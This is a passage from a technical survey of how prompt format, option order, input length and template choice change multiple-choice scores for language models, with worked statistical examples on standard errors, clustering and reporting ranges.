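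Sclar and colleagues kept the scoring rule fixed and changed only the format. They wrote a grammar that breaks a template into descriptors (such as "Passage"), separators, spaces, capitals and numbering styles, and recombines these into other formats a person might plausibly write. Instructions, worked examples and test items stayed the same apart from changes needed to match the labels.

"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested ten randomly chosen prompt formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Across LLaMA-2 and Falcon models of several sizes, the median gap between the highest and lowest accuracy on a task was 7.5 points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't eliminate these differences.

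Some of the median spread is likely to be noise. If ten formats had the same true accuracy of 50 percent and independent errors, a test of 1,000 items would produce an average spread of about 5 points. Every format uses the same items, so the errors aren't independent and the noise is probably smaller. Noise can't explain the largest differences, several of which followed from a single change.

| Change to the format (each row is a different task) | Accuracy before, percent | Accuracy after, percent |
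|---|---|---|
| Colons after "passage" and "answer" replaced by spaces | 4.3 | 82.6 |
| Space added after a double colon | 7.6 | 63.8 |
| Space removed after a double colon | 41.8 | 61.6 |
| Full capitals changed to small letters | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| Initial capitals changed to full capitals | 37.2 | 44.1 |

The task in the first row was to assign a passage to one of four types of stereotype. The model's 4.3 percent accuracy with colons is so far below the 25 percent expected from guessing that the format must have pushed it towards wrong labels. An evaluator who saw only that result could easily conclude that the model lacked the ability.

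The table doesn't support a general rule about good formatting, because adding a space helped in one task and removing it helped in another. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so the choice of format could reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14 percent of the time.

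Testing every format on every item takes a lot of compute, so the FormatSpread program estimates the two extremes with Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each format and updates that range after each small batch of items. To find the best format, it draws a random value from each format's range and tests the format with the highest draw on the next batch. It uses half the evaluations for this search and half to find the worst format. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, the estimated spread was within 1 point of the true one, compared with 4 points when every format got the same number of evaluations.

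### Leaderboards and an attempt to fix the template

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ranked 11 open models on MMLU under more than 20 such variations. Some models moved by up to eight places.

The large shifts in the ranking came from reordering the options, replacing the labels A to D with symbols such as "$" and "&", and changing the scoring method. The ranking barely changed when the researchers removed the topic from the instruction or wrote "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:". Their agreement measure, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for reversed ones, stayed above 0.9 for these wording changes but fell to 0.69 and 0.73 with the two sets of unusual labels.

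Moving every right answer to A lowered it further, to 0.455. Shuffling the options lowered it to 0.56, but that test covered only three subjects, and several models were less than a point apart on it, so chance could have reordered them. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend showing all the options and scoring the text of each one, normalised for length. This reduced the bias towards particular labels, but they acknowledge that it isn't fully robust either.

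Another response is to fix every detail by rule. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) use published scores on ARC-Challenge to show why such rules are needed. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B were nearly level on Hugging Face's leaderboard, at 59.4 and 60.2 percent, but scored 67.6 and 78.6 percent in Meta's documentation for Llama 3.

OLMES prescribes "Question:" and "Answer:" for most tasks. It writes answer labels in the form "A." and puts a space before each one, so that the label in the list is the same token as the label that follows "Answer:". Each task has five hand-picked worked examples, with their answers spread across the labels. OLMES also specifies the scoring correction for each task and allows option-text scoring for small base models that can't yet answer by letter. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) similarly standardises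 the prompts and publishes every prompt and prediction.

A fixed template makes scores reproducible, but it can favour some models because the best format differs between them. Gu and colleagues designed OLMES for base models, so it gives little guidance on chat markers or refusals, which matter most in a search for suppressed knowledge.

### Whether the model or the scoring is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the way evaluators score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased from the original prompts. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the four open models by the probabilities of the answer options. They also had every model write its answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash compared with the correct one.

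On ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma-2-9B scored between 25 and 90 percent by probability, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When judged on its written answers, it averaged 90 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Across the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with probability scoring to 0.92 with written answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, showed the same pattern, so recent model improvements don't seem to explain the steadier results.

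The wording of the templates makes the low scores less surprising. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates asked for replies that begin with words other than the option's label, such as "I have chosen option", and four numbered the options instead of lettering them. Hua and colleagues show convincingly that probability scoring fails when the template and the scored token don't match. Their experiment is weaker evidence about templates that all lead directly to a label.

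Annotators who read the answers to 50 questions per benchmark in all 12 templates also found more variation than the averages suggest. On ARC-Challenge, 86 percent of the questions were always right or always wrong across the templates. On the much harder GPQA-Diamond, only 52 percent were that consistent.

Written answers varied more with the prompt in another study. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) gave nine open instruction-tuned models ten prompts for the same task and used a program to extract the chosen letter from each reply. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst prompts ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 points. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered that William McKinley was on the 500-dollar bill under one prompt, but answered Benjamin Franklin under another.

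These figures leave out one prompt that sharply lowered every model's accuracy. Its instructions were to answer with a single letter and to conclude with "The best answer is", which are hard to follow together. The remaining variation doesn't all come from wording, because some of the prompts included an instruction to reason step by step and others didn't. The same problem affects *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a 2026 audit in which only one of the five prompt variants includes an instruction to reason.

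*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tests six prompt wordings on six models with mathematics problems. It counts unreadable replies separately because plain accuracy treats them as wrong answers. In some of these replies, the model had copied the placeholder "ANSWER" from the prompt. A prompt with one worked example was the most accurate for four of the models, while a version with chat markers did better only for Qwen3-32B. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) treats inconsistency across formats as a fault that further training might reduce. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) separates factual questions from questions about beliefs, where an unstable answer may mean the model has no settled view.

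The most plausible reading is that the scoring method exaggerates the effect of prompt wording and layout, but that a smaller real effect remains on hard questions. Evaluators looking for suppressed knowledge often rely on label probabilities because the model won't write an answer, so they can't switch to the steadier method of having a judge read written answers.

### Readability and refusal

When a new template raises a model's score on hazardous questions, it may have made the answer easier for the evaluator to read, a refusal less likely, or both. For example, the instruction to reply with a single letter puts the label where the evaluator looks for it, and in Llama-3.1-8B it also suppressed most refusals. Omitting chat markers might also have both effects, since developers usually train models to refuse in conversations that contain those markers.

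The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the evidence on prompt format comes mainly from capability tests. It treats sensitivity to format in safety evaluations as a concern that still needs testing and that no study has yet firmly demonstrated.

Harmless questions in the same format help separate the two causes. In this invented example, an answer counts as correct only if the right letter is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.

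| Correct answers, percent | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|
| Model M, hazardous questions | 35 | 55 |
| Model M, harmless questions | 60 | 61 |
| Model N, hazardous questions | 35 | 55 |
| Model N, harmless questions | 40 | 60 |

Both models score 20 points higher on hazardous questions with the second template. Model N gains as much on harmless questions, so the template probably made its answers easier to read. Model M gains almost nothing on harmless questions, which suggests that the template made it refuse less often.

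The evaluator can check this by rescoring the same outputs, comparing only the four answer letters. If the first template only put a refusal ahead of the letters, Model M would now score about 55 percent with both templates. If the gap remains, the template also changed the ranking of the letters, so fewer refusals alone don't explain the gain. The evaluator can also look at the most probable token on the failed questions, where "I" suggests a refusal and "The" suggests an ordinary sentence.

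### Choosing the best of many templates

A poor template can hide knowledge, which gives evaluators a reason to try many. If they choose the highest-scoring template using the same items that produce the reported score, that score will tend to be too high, because the template's lead is partly due to luck. Nalbandyan and colleagues say that most evaluation reports give a single figure from a prompt tuned to maximise it.

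Suppose that *k* templates have the same true accuracy *p* and that their measured accuracies have independent, roughly normal errors with standard error *s*. The expected highest score is then

*p* + *c*ₖ × *s*,

where *c*ₖ is the average maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.5 for 10 templates and 2.25 for 50. On WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, a model that only guesses has a standard error of 2.1 points. The best of 50 templates would score nearly 30 percent on average, which is above the range of 21 to 29 percent that an evaluator would accept as guessing. Real templates usually give related answers, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of attempts.

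To prevent this, the evaluator divides the questions at random, chooses the template on one half and reports its accuracy on the held-out half. Luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the guessing model again averages 25 percent. To use all 408 questions, the evaluator can then swap the halves, choose again and average the two held-out results. Closely related questions should stay in the same half, and both halves need hazardous questions, because a template chosen only on harmless ones may not reduce refusals.

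Choosing a template on one half of the items and testing it on the other doesn't protect against a template that favours a label. If C is the right answer to 35 percent of the questions in both halves, a template that pushes the model towards C will be selected and will also do well on the held-out half. The evaluator has to balance the right answers over the labels first, or rotate the options while choosing the template.

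## How the length of the input changes the result

Making the prompt longer can change the score even when the template's wording stays the same. "Input length" can mean four different things, and each affects the score differently.

| What gets longer | What changes for the model | Likely effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The text under judgement | It has more evidence | Higher, if the model can use the evidence |
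| Irrelevant text around it (padding) | It has no more evidence | None, or lower |
| The set of worked examples | It sees the format and certain labels more often | Either direction |
| The list of options | It has more rivals to compare, and guessing succeeds less often | Lower |

Suppose a model has to assign a passage to one of four authors, and each word favours the true author over each rival by an average of 0.02 in log-probability. If the words were independent, the probability of the true author after *n* words would typically be

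*P* = exp(0.02*n*) / [exp(0.02*n*) + 3].

In this invented example, the probability of the correct author is 35 percent after 25 words, 71 percent after 100 and 99.9 percent after 400. Evidence grows more slowly in real prose because neighbouring words reveal some of the same information. Still, a score near chance on 25-word extracts is weak evidence that a model can't recognise the authors.

*LLM Microscope* (2025) defines a measure of how much a text *C* helps with a question *q*:

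gain(*C*) = log *P*(right answer | *q*, *C*) − log *P*(right answer | *q*).

Relevant text should give a positive gain. Padding should give a gain of zero, and a negative value means that it did harm.

Worked examples do more than lengthen the prompt. To tell whether length caused a change in scores between one example and five, an evaluator needs a control prompt with neutral text in place of the four extra examples.

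### True/false questions with padding

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, held each question and its evidence fixed while they added text. Their 300 basic questions each depend on two facts. For example, the model reads in one paragraph that a man is in John's living room and in another that the room has a marble floor, and it has to decide whether the man is in a marble-floored room. Each item had about 250 tokens before they added text, and they extended it to 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens.

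Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote their answers, and a program searched each answer for "true" or "false". Average accuracy fell from 92 percent at 250 tokens to 68 percent at 3,000. Levy and colleagues plot the averages for the lengths in between but don't list them. They describe a significant drop beyond 500 tokens, even when the two key paragraphs were next to each other.

Some models also answered "False" more often as the input grew, although half of the correct answers were "True". Overall accuracy can hide this bias. A hypothetical model that gets 91 percent of the false items and 45 percent of the true items right has an accuracy of 68 percent, the same as a model that gets 68 percent of each right. Only separate accuracies for the two labels distinguish these models. Rotating the options would not remove the bias, because the preference is for the word "False" wherever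 it appears.

Longer inputs also led to more replies that contained neither label, often with a remark that the text lacked the necessary information. Levy and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. Scoring fixed answer options would rule out such replies, so it might show a smaller drop in accuracy.

Having to search for the facts explains only part of the drop in accuracy on longer inputs. Accuracy still fell when the added text was just copies of the two key paragraphs, although it fell less for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scattering the facts made the task harder. In *Eureka* (2024), which uses the same questions, GPT-4o scored 96 percent at 3,000 tokens when the key paragraphs were at the start and 77 percent when they were in random places.

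### Does length alone do harm?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested much longer inputs in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. For MMLU, they usually put the filler between the question and its four options and asked the model to write the number of the right option. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Filler (MMLU accuracy, percent) | None | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
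|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 63.2 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 39.0 |
| Whitespace | 63.2 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Whitespace before the question | 62.9 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| Masked tokens | 62.8 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 41.7 |

Masking hides the filler from the model's attention but leaves the question and options as far apart as before. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the input, Llama could still repeat 97 percent of the problems word for word, so it had not lost access to them. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone lowers performance.

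Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the masking test on two other open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both lost 11 to 18 points of accuracy on MMLU at 30,000 masked tokens. But Liu disputes the interpretation, because masking creates long gaps between positions, and models never encounter such gaps in training. On a smaller Qwen model at 4,096 tokens, MMLU accuracy was 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 percent with readable neutral text, 53.9 percent with masked text and 36.0 percent with whitespace, which Du and colleagues had chosen as the least distracting filler.

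This objection doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B lost 24 points with the essays, which were ordinary readable text. Liu tested readable filler on MMLU only up to about 4,000 tokens, so the cause of the loss at 30,000 tokens is still unknown.

In Liu's main experiment, a long text contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and Liu measured the log-probability of the right number at the end of the prompt. With neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model remained at least 96 percent accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar statements, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

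Liu explains this by the way a model divides its attention. The share that goes to the evidence is

*a* = exp(*s*) / [exp(*s*) + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)],

where *s* is the attention score of the evidence and *s*ⱼ is the score of each other token. Suppose the evidence has a score of 6. A thousand filler tokens with scores of −2 leave it with 75 percent of the attention, while two rivals with scores of 6 leave it with only 33 percent. In Liu's data, the measured share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the loss, and the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8 percent. Liu didn't manipulate the attention directly, so these figures don't prove that it caused the failures.

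Even a little irrelevant text before a question may affect the result. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that such text lowered the logit of the right answer, and that the effect stopped growing at about 50 tokens. A lower logit changes a forced choice only if the other options' logits fall less.

#### Larger and newer models

Evidence on stronger models comes from written answers. In Du and colleagues' tests with 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9. Claude fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it probably failed to give a usable answer on many questions. The published table also has identical figures for Claude on two unrelated tasks, which suggests a copying error.

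*Reasoning Shift* (2026) covers more recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking. Accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell by 9 to 15 percent when the problems came with long irrelevant text or were part of a larger task. The models also wrote up to 74 percent fewer reasoning tokens. Letter scoring without reasoning would not detect this effect.

### More options to choose from

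Adding options lengthens the prompt and lowers the chance level, from 25 percent with four options to 1 percent with a hundred. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, correct for this with

corrected accuracy = (*A* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*),

where *A* is accuracy and *N* the number of options. The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Their models had to find the one misspelled sentence in a list of Korean sentences and write its number. The table shows the harder of their two sets.

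| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Corrected, 4 options | Corrected, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8 | 85.7 | 98.4 | 85.6 |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0 | 56.6 | 85.3 | 56.2 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6 | 21.2 | 90.1 | 20.4 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81.2 | 14.0 | 74.9 | 13.1 |

The large drops in corrected accuracy between the two columns show that the models did not always either know an answer or guess blindly. If they had, their corrected accuracy would be the same in both columns. Many of their correct choices among four sentences depended on having few plausible alternatives. With 100 options, HyperCLOVAX-Think also chose one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the right answer appeared there.

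In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities behind such failures. They scored the number labelling each option and compared the correct option's score with that of the highest-scoring wrong option. As the number of options rose from 5 to 160, the correct option's average lead per token in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.57 to −0.10, so a wrong option typically scored higher. Larger models also do worse with more options. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 scored 98.5 percent with 5 options, 77.5 percent with 160 and 49.0 percent with 640.

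Lin and colleagues tested whether prompt length was responsible by adding up to 7,520 irrelevant tokens without adding options. On a task of finding the relevant passage, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +7.0 points. On the diagnosis task it fell by 1.0 to 8.5 points, far less than it fell when they added options. However, the filler was a repeated notice that it was irrelevant, and ordinary prose may be harder to ignore. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found little change after more than doubling the length of its inputs, but it also marked the added text as irrelevant.

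### A passage before or after the options

When a question concerns a passage, the order of the parts can matter more than their length. In most language models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the options come first, the model represents them before it reaches the passage and can't revise those representations later. Only the tokens after the passage can draw on both the options and the whole passage, so under letter scoring the model must compare them at the end of the prompt.

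*It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) compared question-first and passage-first prompts in reading comprehension. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) used letter scoring on 21 open models and four reading tests to study why the order matters. Average accuracy was 69.3 percent with the passage first and 54.5 percent with the passage last, which is almost the same as with no passage. Adding five worked examples raised the passage-last score by only 3.1 points, so unfamiliarity with the layout doesn't explain much of the gap.

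Two interventions support the left-to-right explanation. Accuracy fell to 42.5 percent when Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, and rose to 62.8 percent when they put the passage last but repeated the options after it. Models that read in both directions showed almost no gap between the two orders.

The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two tests with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones. Ok and Lee attribute this to passage length, but the tests also differ in how much the passage helps. On one of the short-passage tests, about school science, models scored 87 percent even with the passage last, so they had little room to improve.

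Written reasoning lets a model compare the options with the passage again. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which wrote its answers, scored about 12 points lower when the passage came last. Step-by-step reasoning reduced that gap to 2 points. An evaluator who scores labels without reasoning should therefore put the passage first.

### Separating evidence from padding

There is little direct evidence on how input length affects the scores of fixed answer options. Liu scored one number rather than a list of options, Lin and colleagues scored lists of increasing length, and Ok and Lee varied the order of the prompt's parts. None of them compared adding relevant text with adding equally long filler while keeping the options the same.

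An evaluator can run that comparison on the author question. Each item starts with a 50-word extract, which the evaluator lengthens to 200 and 800 words in two ways. One series adds the text that comes before the extract in the original, and the other adds neutral filler written by someone other than the four candidate authors. The extract always stays directly before the question, and the options come last. The evaluator needs several different fillers, since any one of them might resemble a candidate's style by chance. Each item has five versions, so running them all under the four cyclic rotations of the options takes 20 passes through the model.

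For each version, let *M* be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the strongest wrong label, averaged over the rotations. The change from the short extract to the long one then splits into two parts:

*M*(long) − *M*(short) = [*M*(long) − *M*(padded)] + [*M*(padded) − *M*(short)].

The first bracket measures what relevant text adds at equal length, and the second measures the effect of padding. If *M* is 0.4 for the short extract, 1.6 for the long one and 0.1 for the padded one, the evidence raised *M* by 1.5 and the extra length lowered it by 0.3. This split assumes that extra length has the same effect whether the added text is relevant or filler, which may not be exactly true.

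| Explanation | Longer extract | Same extract with padding |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the added evidence | *M* rises | *M* stays about the same |
| The model can't use the added evidence | *M* stays about the same | *M* stays about the same |
| Length itself does harm | *M* rises less than the evidence warrants, or falls | *M* falls by a similar amount with every filler |
| Particular fillers distract the model | *M* rises | *M* falls with some fillers only |
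| Length strengthens a label preference | Accuracy depends more on where the right answer is | The same |
| The model is less inclined to answer with a label | Option mass falls | Option mass falls |

The flip rate should rise if padding makes the model less certain, and the positional skew should rise if padding strengthens a label preference. The evaluator should compare flip rates alongside accuracy, because accuracy limits how high the flip rate can go. Ok and colleagues show that with *K* options and accuracy *A*, the flip rate can't exceed *K*(1 − *A*). With four options, at most 20 percent of questions can flip at 95 percent accuracy, but all of them can at 75 percent.

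WMDP questions have no passage to extend, so only the padding series applies to them. Padding could change how strongly the model tends to refuse and how well it recalls the answer. Testing harmless questions at the same lengths and recording the option mass would help distinguish these effects.

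## How to report a score that depends on its setup

Option order, template and input length can each change a letter score by several points, so an evaluator has to state what the reported accuracy estimates. The three common choices each need a different experiment.

| Quantity | Design | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Performance under one named setup | One run, with every detail fixed in advance | The model scores this much on this exact test |
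| Average over a stated family of setups | Every setup in the family, or a random sample of them | The model typically scores this much when asked in these ways |
| The best that can be elicited | A search on some items and a final score on others | The model can score at least this much |

A score from one named setup is enough to compare a new model with published scores from the same test. An average over a family of templates is fairer for ranking models, because no single template can decide the order. The best elicited score suits a search for hidden knowledge, where a clumsy prompt should not count against the model. That score is only a lower bound on what the model knows, since an untried prompt may do better.

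These aims also determine how much an evaluator may adapt the test to each model. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the scoring criteria should always be the same for every model. The prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

### Twelve runs of one test

In this invented example, an evaluator gives a model 500 four-option items in three templates, with each item's options shown in all four cyclic rotations. The evaluator then groups the runs by the label of the right answer.

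| Accuracy, percent | Right answer at A | At B | At C | At D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 62 | 58 | 57 | 51 | 57 |
| Template 2 | 66 | 64 | 63 | 59 | 63 |
| Template 3 | 61 | 61 | 59 | 59 | 60 |

The overall mean is 60 percent, the twelve scores range from 51 to 66, and the standard deviation of the three template means is 3 points.

If the named setup is template 1 with the options in their published order, one run should score about 57 percent when the right answers are spread evenly over the labels. The average over the family is 60 percent. The best elicited score is 63 percent. One run scored 66 percent, but it doesn't count because every right answer was at A, which rewarded a preference for A. An evaluator can search for the best template on separate items, but should average over the rotations of the options.

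Template 3 has a lower mean score than template 2 but depends much less on the label. The gap between its best and worst placement is 2 points, compared with 7 for template 2. An evaluator who can run only one rotation might reasonably prefer template 3.

### Why twelve runs are not twelve samples

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of similar questions. The standard error then describes how far the score might move with a different draw. For *n* answers marked right or wrong and an accuracy of *p*, it is

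SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

A score of 60 percent from one run on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 55.7 to 64.3 percent.

The twelve runs reuse the same 500 questions, so their 6,000 answers are not independent, and putting 6,000 into the formula gives a standard error that is too small, 0.6 points. If the model answered each question the same way in all twelve runs, the last eleven would add no information about how it would do on new questions, and the error would remain 2.2 points.

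The evaluator should instead average the twelve results for each item and calculate the error from the 500 averages:

SE = (standard deviation of the item averages)/√500.

If that standard deviation is 0.37, the eleven extra runs reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.7, a much smaller reduction than the pooled calculation gives.

Clustered standard errors give the same result and also work when some items have more runs than others. A cluster is a group of answers that may resemble one another, in this case all the answers to one item. With *N* answers in total, *s* for the score of an answer and *s̄* for the overall mean,

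SE(clustered) = √[SE(pooled)² + (1/*N*²) Σ_c Σ_{i≠j} (*s*ᵢ,c − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ,c − *s̄*)],

where *c* runs over the clusters and *i* and *j* over pairs of answers within one cluster. The added term is near zero if answers to the same item are unrelated, and it grows as they agree more.

In the example, the clustered error is about 2.6 times the pooled error. Miller found a similar effect in real tests with Anthropic models. The clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, where many questions share a passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages. If a hazardous-knowledge test has several questions about one organism, all runs of those questions belong in one cluster.

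#### Other templates

The error of 1.7 points applies to the average over these three templates. To generalize to other templates of the same kind, the evaluator has to treat the three as a sample too. Their means have a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives a second error of 3/√3, or 1.7 points. Adding the two errors in quadrature gives a total of about 2.4 points.

Even that is optimistic, because three values give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. A 95 percent interval that accounts for this would extend about 7.5 points in each direction for the templates alone. The evaluator should therefore limit the claim to the three templates or test more templates. Rotations don't raise this problem, because the four rotations put every option under every label.

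#### Comparing two setups

Template 2 beat template 1 by 6 points on the same 500 items. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference on each item first, so that differences in difficulty between items largely cancel out. With *r* for the correlation between the two sets of item scores,

SE(difference) = √[SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂].

Suppose each template mean has a standard error of 1.8 points and *r* is 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then 1.1 points, and its 95 percent interval runs from 3.8 to 8.2. If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the interval would run from about 1 to 11. The two templates' separate intervals overlap even though the difference is clear, so checking whether error bars overlap is a poor test of whether a setup matters.

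Detecting a small difference takes many questions, even with pairing. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80 percent of the time. By the same formula, the smallest difference that a 500-question test would detect that often is 4.2 points.

An evaluator can't conclude that the setup makes no difference just because they didn't find one. Ku gave eight reasoning models the law school questions with three prompts: a plain request, detailed instructions for working through the question, and an instruction to answer with only a letter. On a 77-question test, one small model scored 53.2, 59.7 and 70.1 percent, a statistically significant difference. On 1,037 questions, the same model scored 63.2, 61.7 and 62.7 percent, which was not a significant difference.

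Ku then used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons between prompts. The two small models passed none, although their scores did not differ significantly, so the test was too imprecise to show whether the prompt changed their scores by more than 2 points. All these models were scored on written answers, so the results don't establish that label probabilities are equally steady.

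#### Using the probability itself

Letter scoring usually records only whether the right label had the highest probability. The evaluator can instead use the probability of the right label as each item's score. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, this reduces the variance of the score to a third of what a single sampled answer would give.

Reporting mean probability instead of accuracy changes what the score means. A model that gives the right label a probability of 60 percent on every item has a mean probability of 60 percent but an accuracy of 100 percent. For a model that tends to refuse, the evaluator must say whether the probabilities come from before or after rescaling.

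### What averages leave out

Two models with the same average can behave differently on individual items. Besides the flip rate, an evaluator can report all-rotations accuracy, the share of items on which the model chooses the right option in every rotation. The table shows both measures for three imaginary models on a four-option test.

| Model | Mean accuracy, percent | All-rotations accuracy, percent | Flip rate, percent |
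|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Knows 60 percent of the answers and otherwise answers A | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Always picks the longest option, which is right 40 percent of the time | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A model that always answers A scores zero on all-rotations accuracy, because the right option is at A in only one of the four rotations. The chance level is also much lower, since a model that guesses independently in each rotation is right all four times on 0.4 percent of the items.

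All-rotations accuracy doesn't expose a model that picks the longest option, because that option stays the longest wherever it appears. Finding such clues still requires a run with the questions removed. All-rotations accuracy can also be too strict as a measure of knowledge, since a model may choose the right answer in three rotations but miss it in the fourth because it strongly prefers another label.

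Suppose that under template 2 the model answered 230 of the 500 items correctly in all four rotations, 55 in three, 50 in two, 75 in one and 90 in none. Its mean accuracy is 63 percent, as in the earlier table, and its all-rotations accuracy is 46 percent. The 180 items it got right in some rotations but not others flipped, as did any of the 90 on which it moved from one wrong option to another.

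#### A steady average over unsteady items

Averages can hide most of this movement, as Han (2026) found in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han tested a version of Qwen3.8-27B that had received further safety training on KoBBQ, a Korean set of three-option questions about social stereotypes. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose the option for "unknown". Han recorded the letters the model wrote at temperature 0, not its label probabilities.

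Han obtained answers to 1,402 ambiguous questions under all three rotations. The model abstained 92.6 percent of the time when the "unknown" option came first, 95.4 percent when it came second and 95.2 percent when it came third. With a single fixed rotation, the average abstention rate was off by only 0.21 points. But the model switched between abstaining and answering on 7.8 percent of the questions (about 109) when only the order changed, and most of those switches cancelled out in the average.

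Small shifts still matter when a result has to meet a threshold. Han had decided beforehand that the model should abstain on at least 93 percent of ambiguous questions. In ten runs on all 8,139 questions, each with a different assignment of rotations to questions, the abstention rate ranged from 92.60 to 93.16 percent. The model met the threshold in two of the ten runs.

A standard error would have given the same warning without the ten runs. The average of 92.81 percent was 0.19 points below the threshold, while the standard error would be about 0.3 points even if all the questions were independent. The questions are not independent, because KoBBQ generates them from a few hundred sentence patterns. When Han clustered the standard errors by pattern, some differences between models that had been significant with the questions treated as independent no longer were. An evaluator who uses a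 threshold should therefore report the score's distance from it and the standard error, and call a result this close undecided.

### Ranges and quantiles over many setups

Twelve runs are enough for three templates, but a larger set of setups needs a summary. SCORE, Nalbandyan and colleagues' framework, reports the mean, lowest and highest accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, it combines 24 written answers per item: nine from different prompts, ten from moving the right answer to each position, and five from repeated sampling at temperature 0.7.

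SCORE also reports a consistency rate, which is the share of pairs of answers to an item that agree, averaged over the items. If a model chooses the same option in three of four rotations, three of the six pairs agree, so the item is 50 percent consistent. The flip rate would count both this item and one with four different answers as flips, but the consistency rate distinguishes them.

Reporting the range of scores can show differences between models that are not visible in their best scores. On AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions, the best scores of Yi-1.5-34B and Llama-3-70B were almost equal, at 71.1 and 72.4 percent, but their lowest were 60.6 and 68.8 percent. When Nalbandyan and colleagues repeated the same prompt, the smallest model, Qwen2-7B, gave the most consistent answers on both multiple-choice tests, although its accuracy was low.

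The range between the lowest and highest score tends to grow with the number of setups, but the standard deviation doesn't. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 setups and 3.9 for 24. A range is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the number of setups.

#### PromptEval

Testing 500 items in 100 templates would take 50,000 answers for a single option order. PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates how accuracy is distributed over all the templates from a small share of those answers. It adapts item response theory, which test designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. Here the templates take the place of the students:

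*P*(right answer with template *i* on item *j*) = 1/[1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ))],

where *θ*ᵢ describes how well template *i* works and *β*ⱼ how hard item *j* is.

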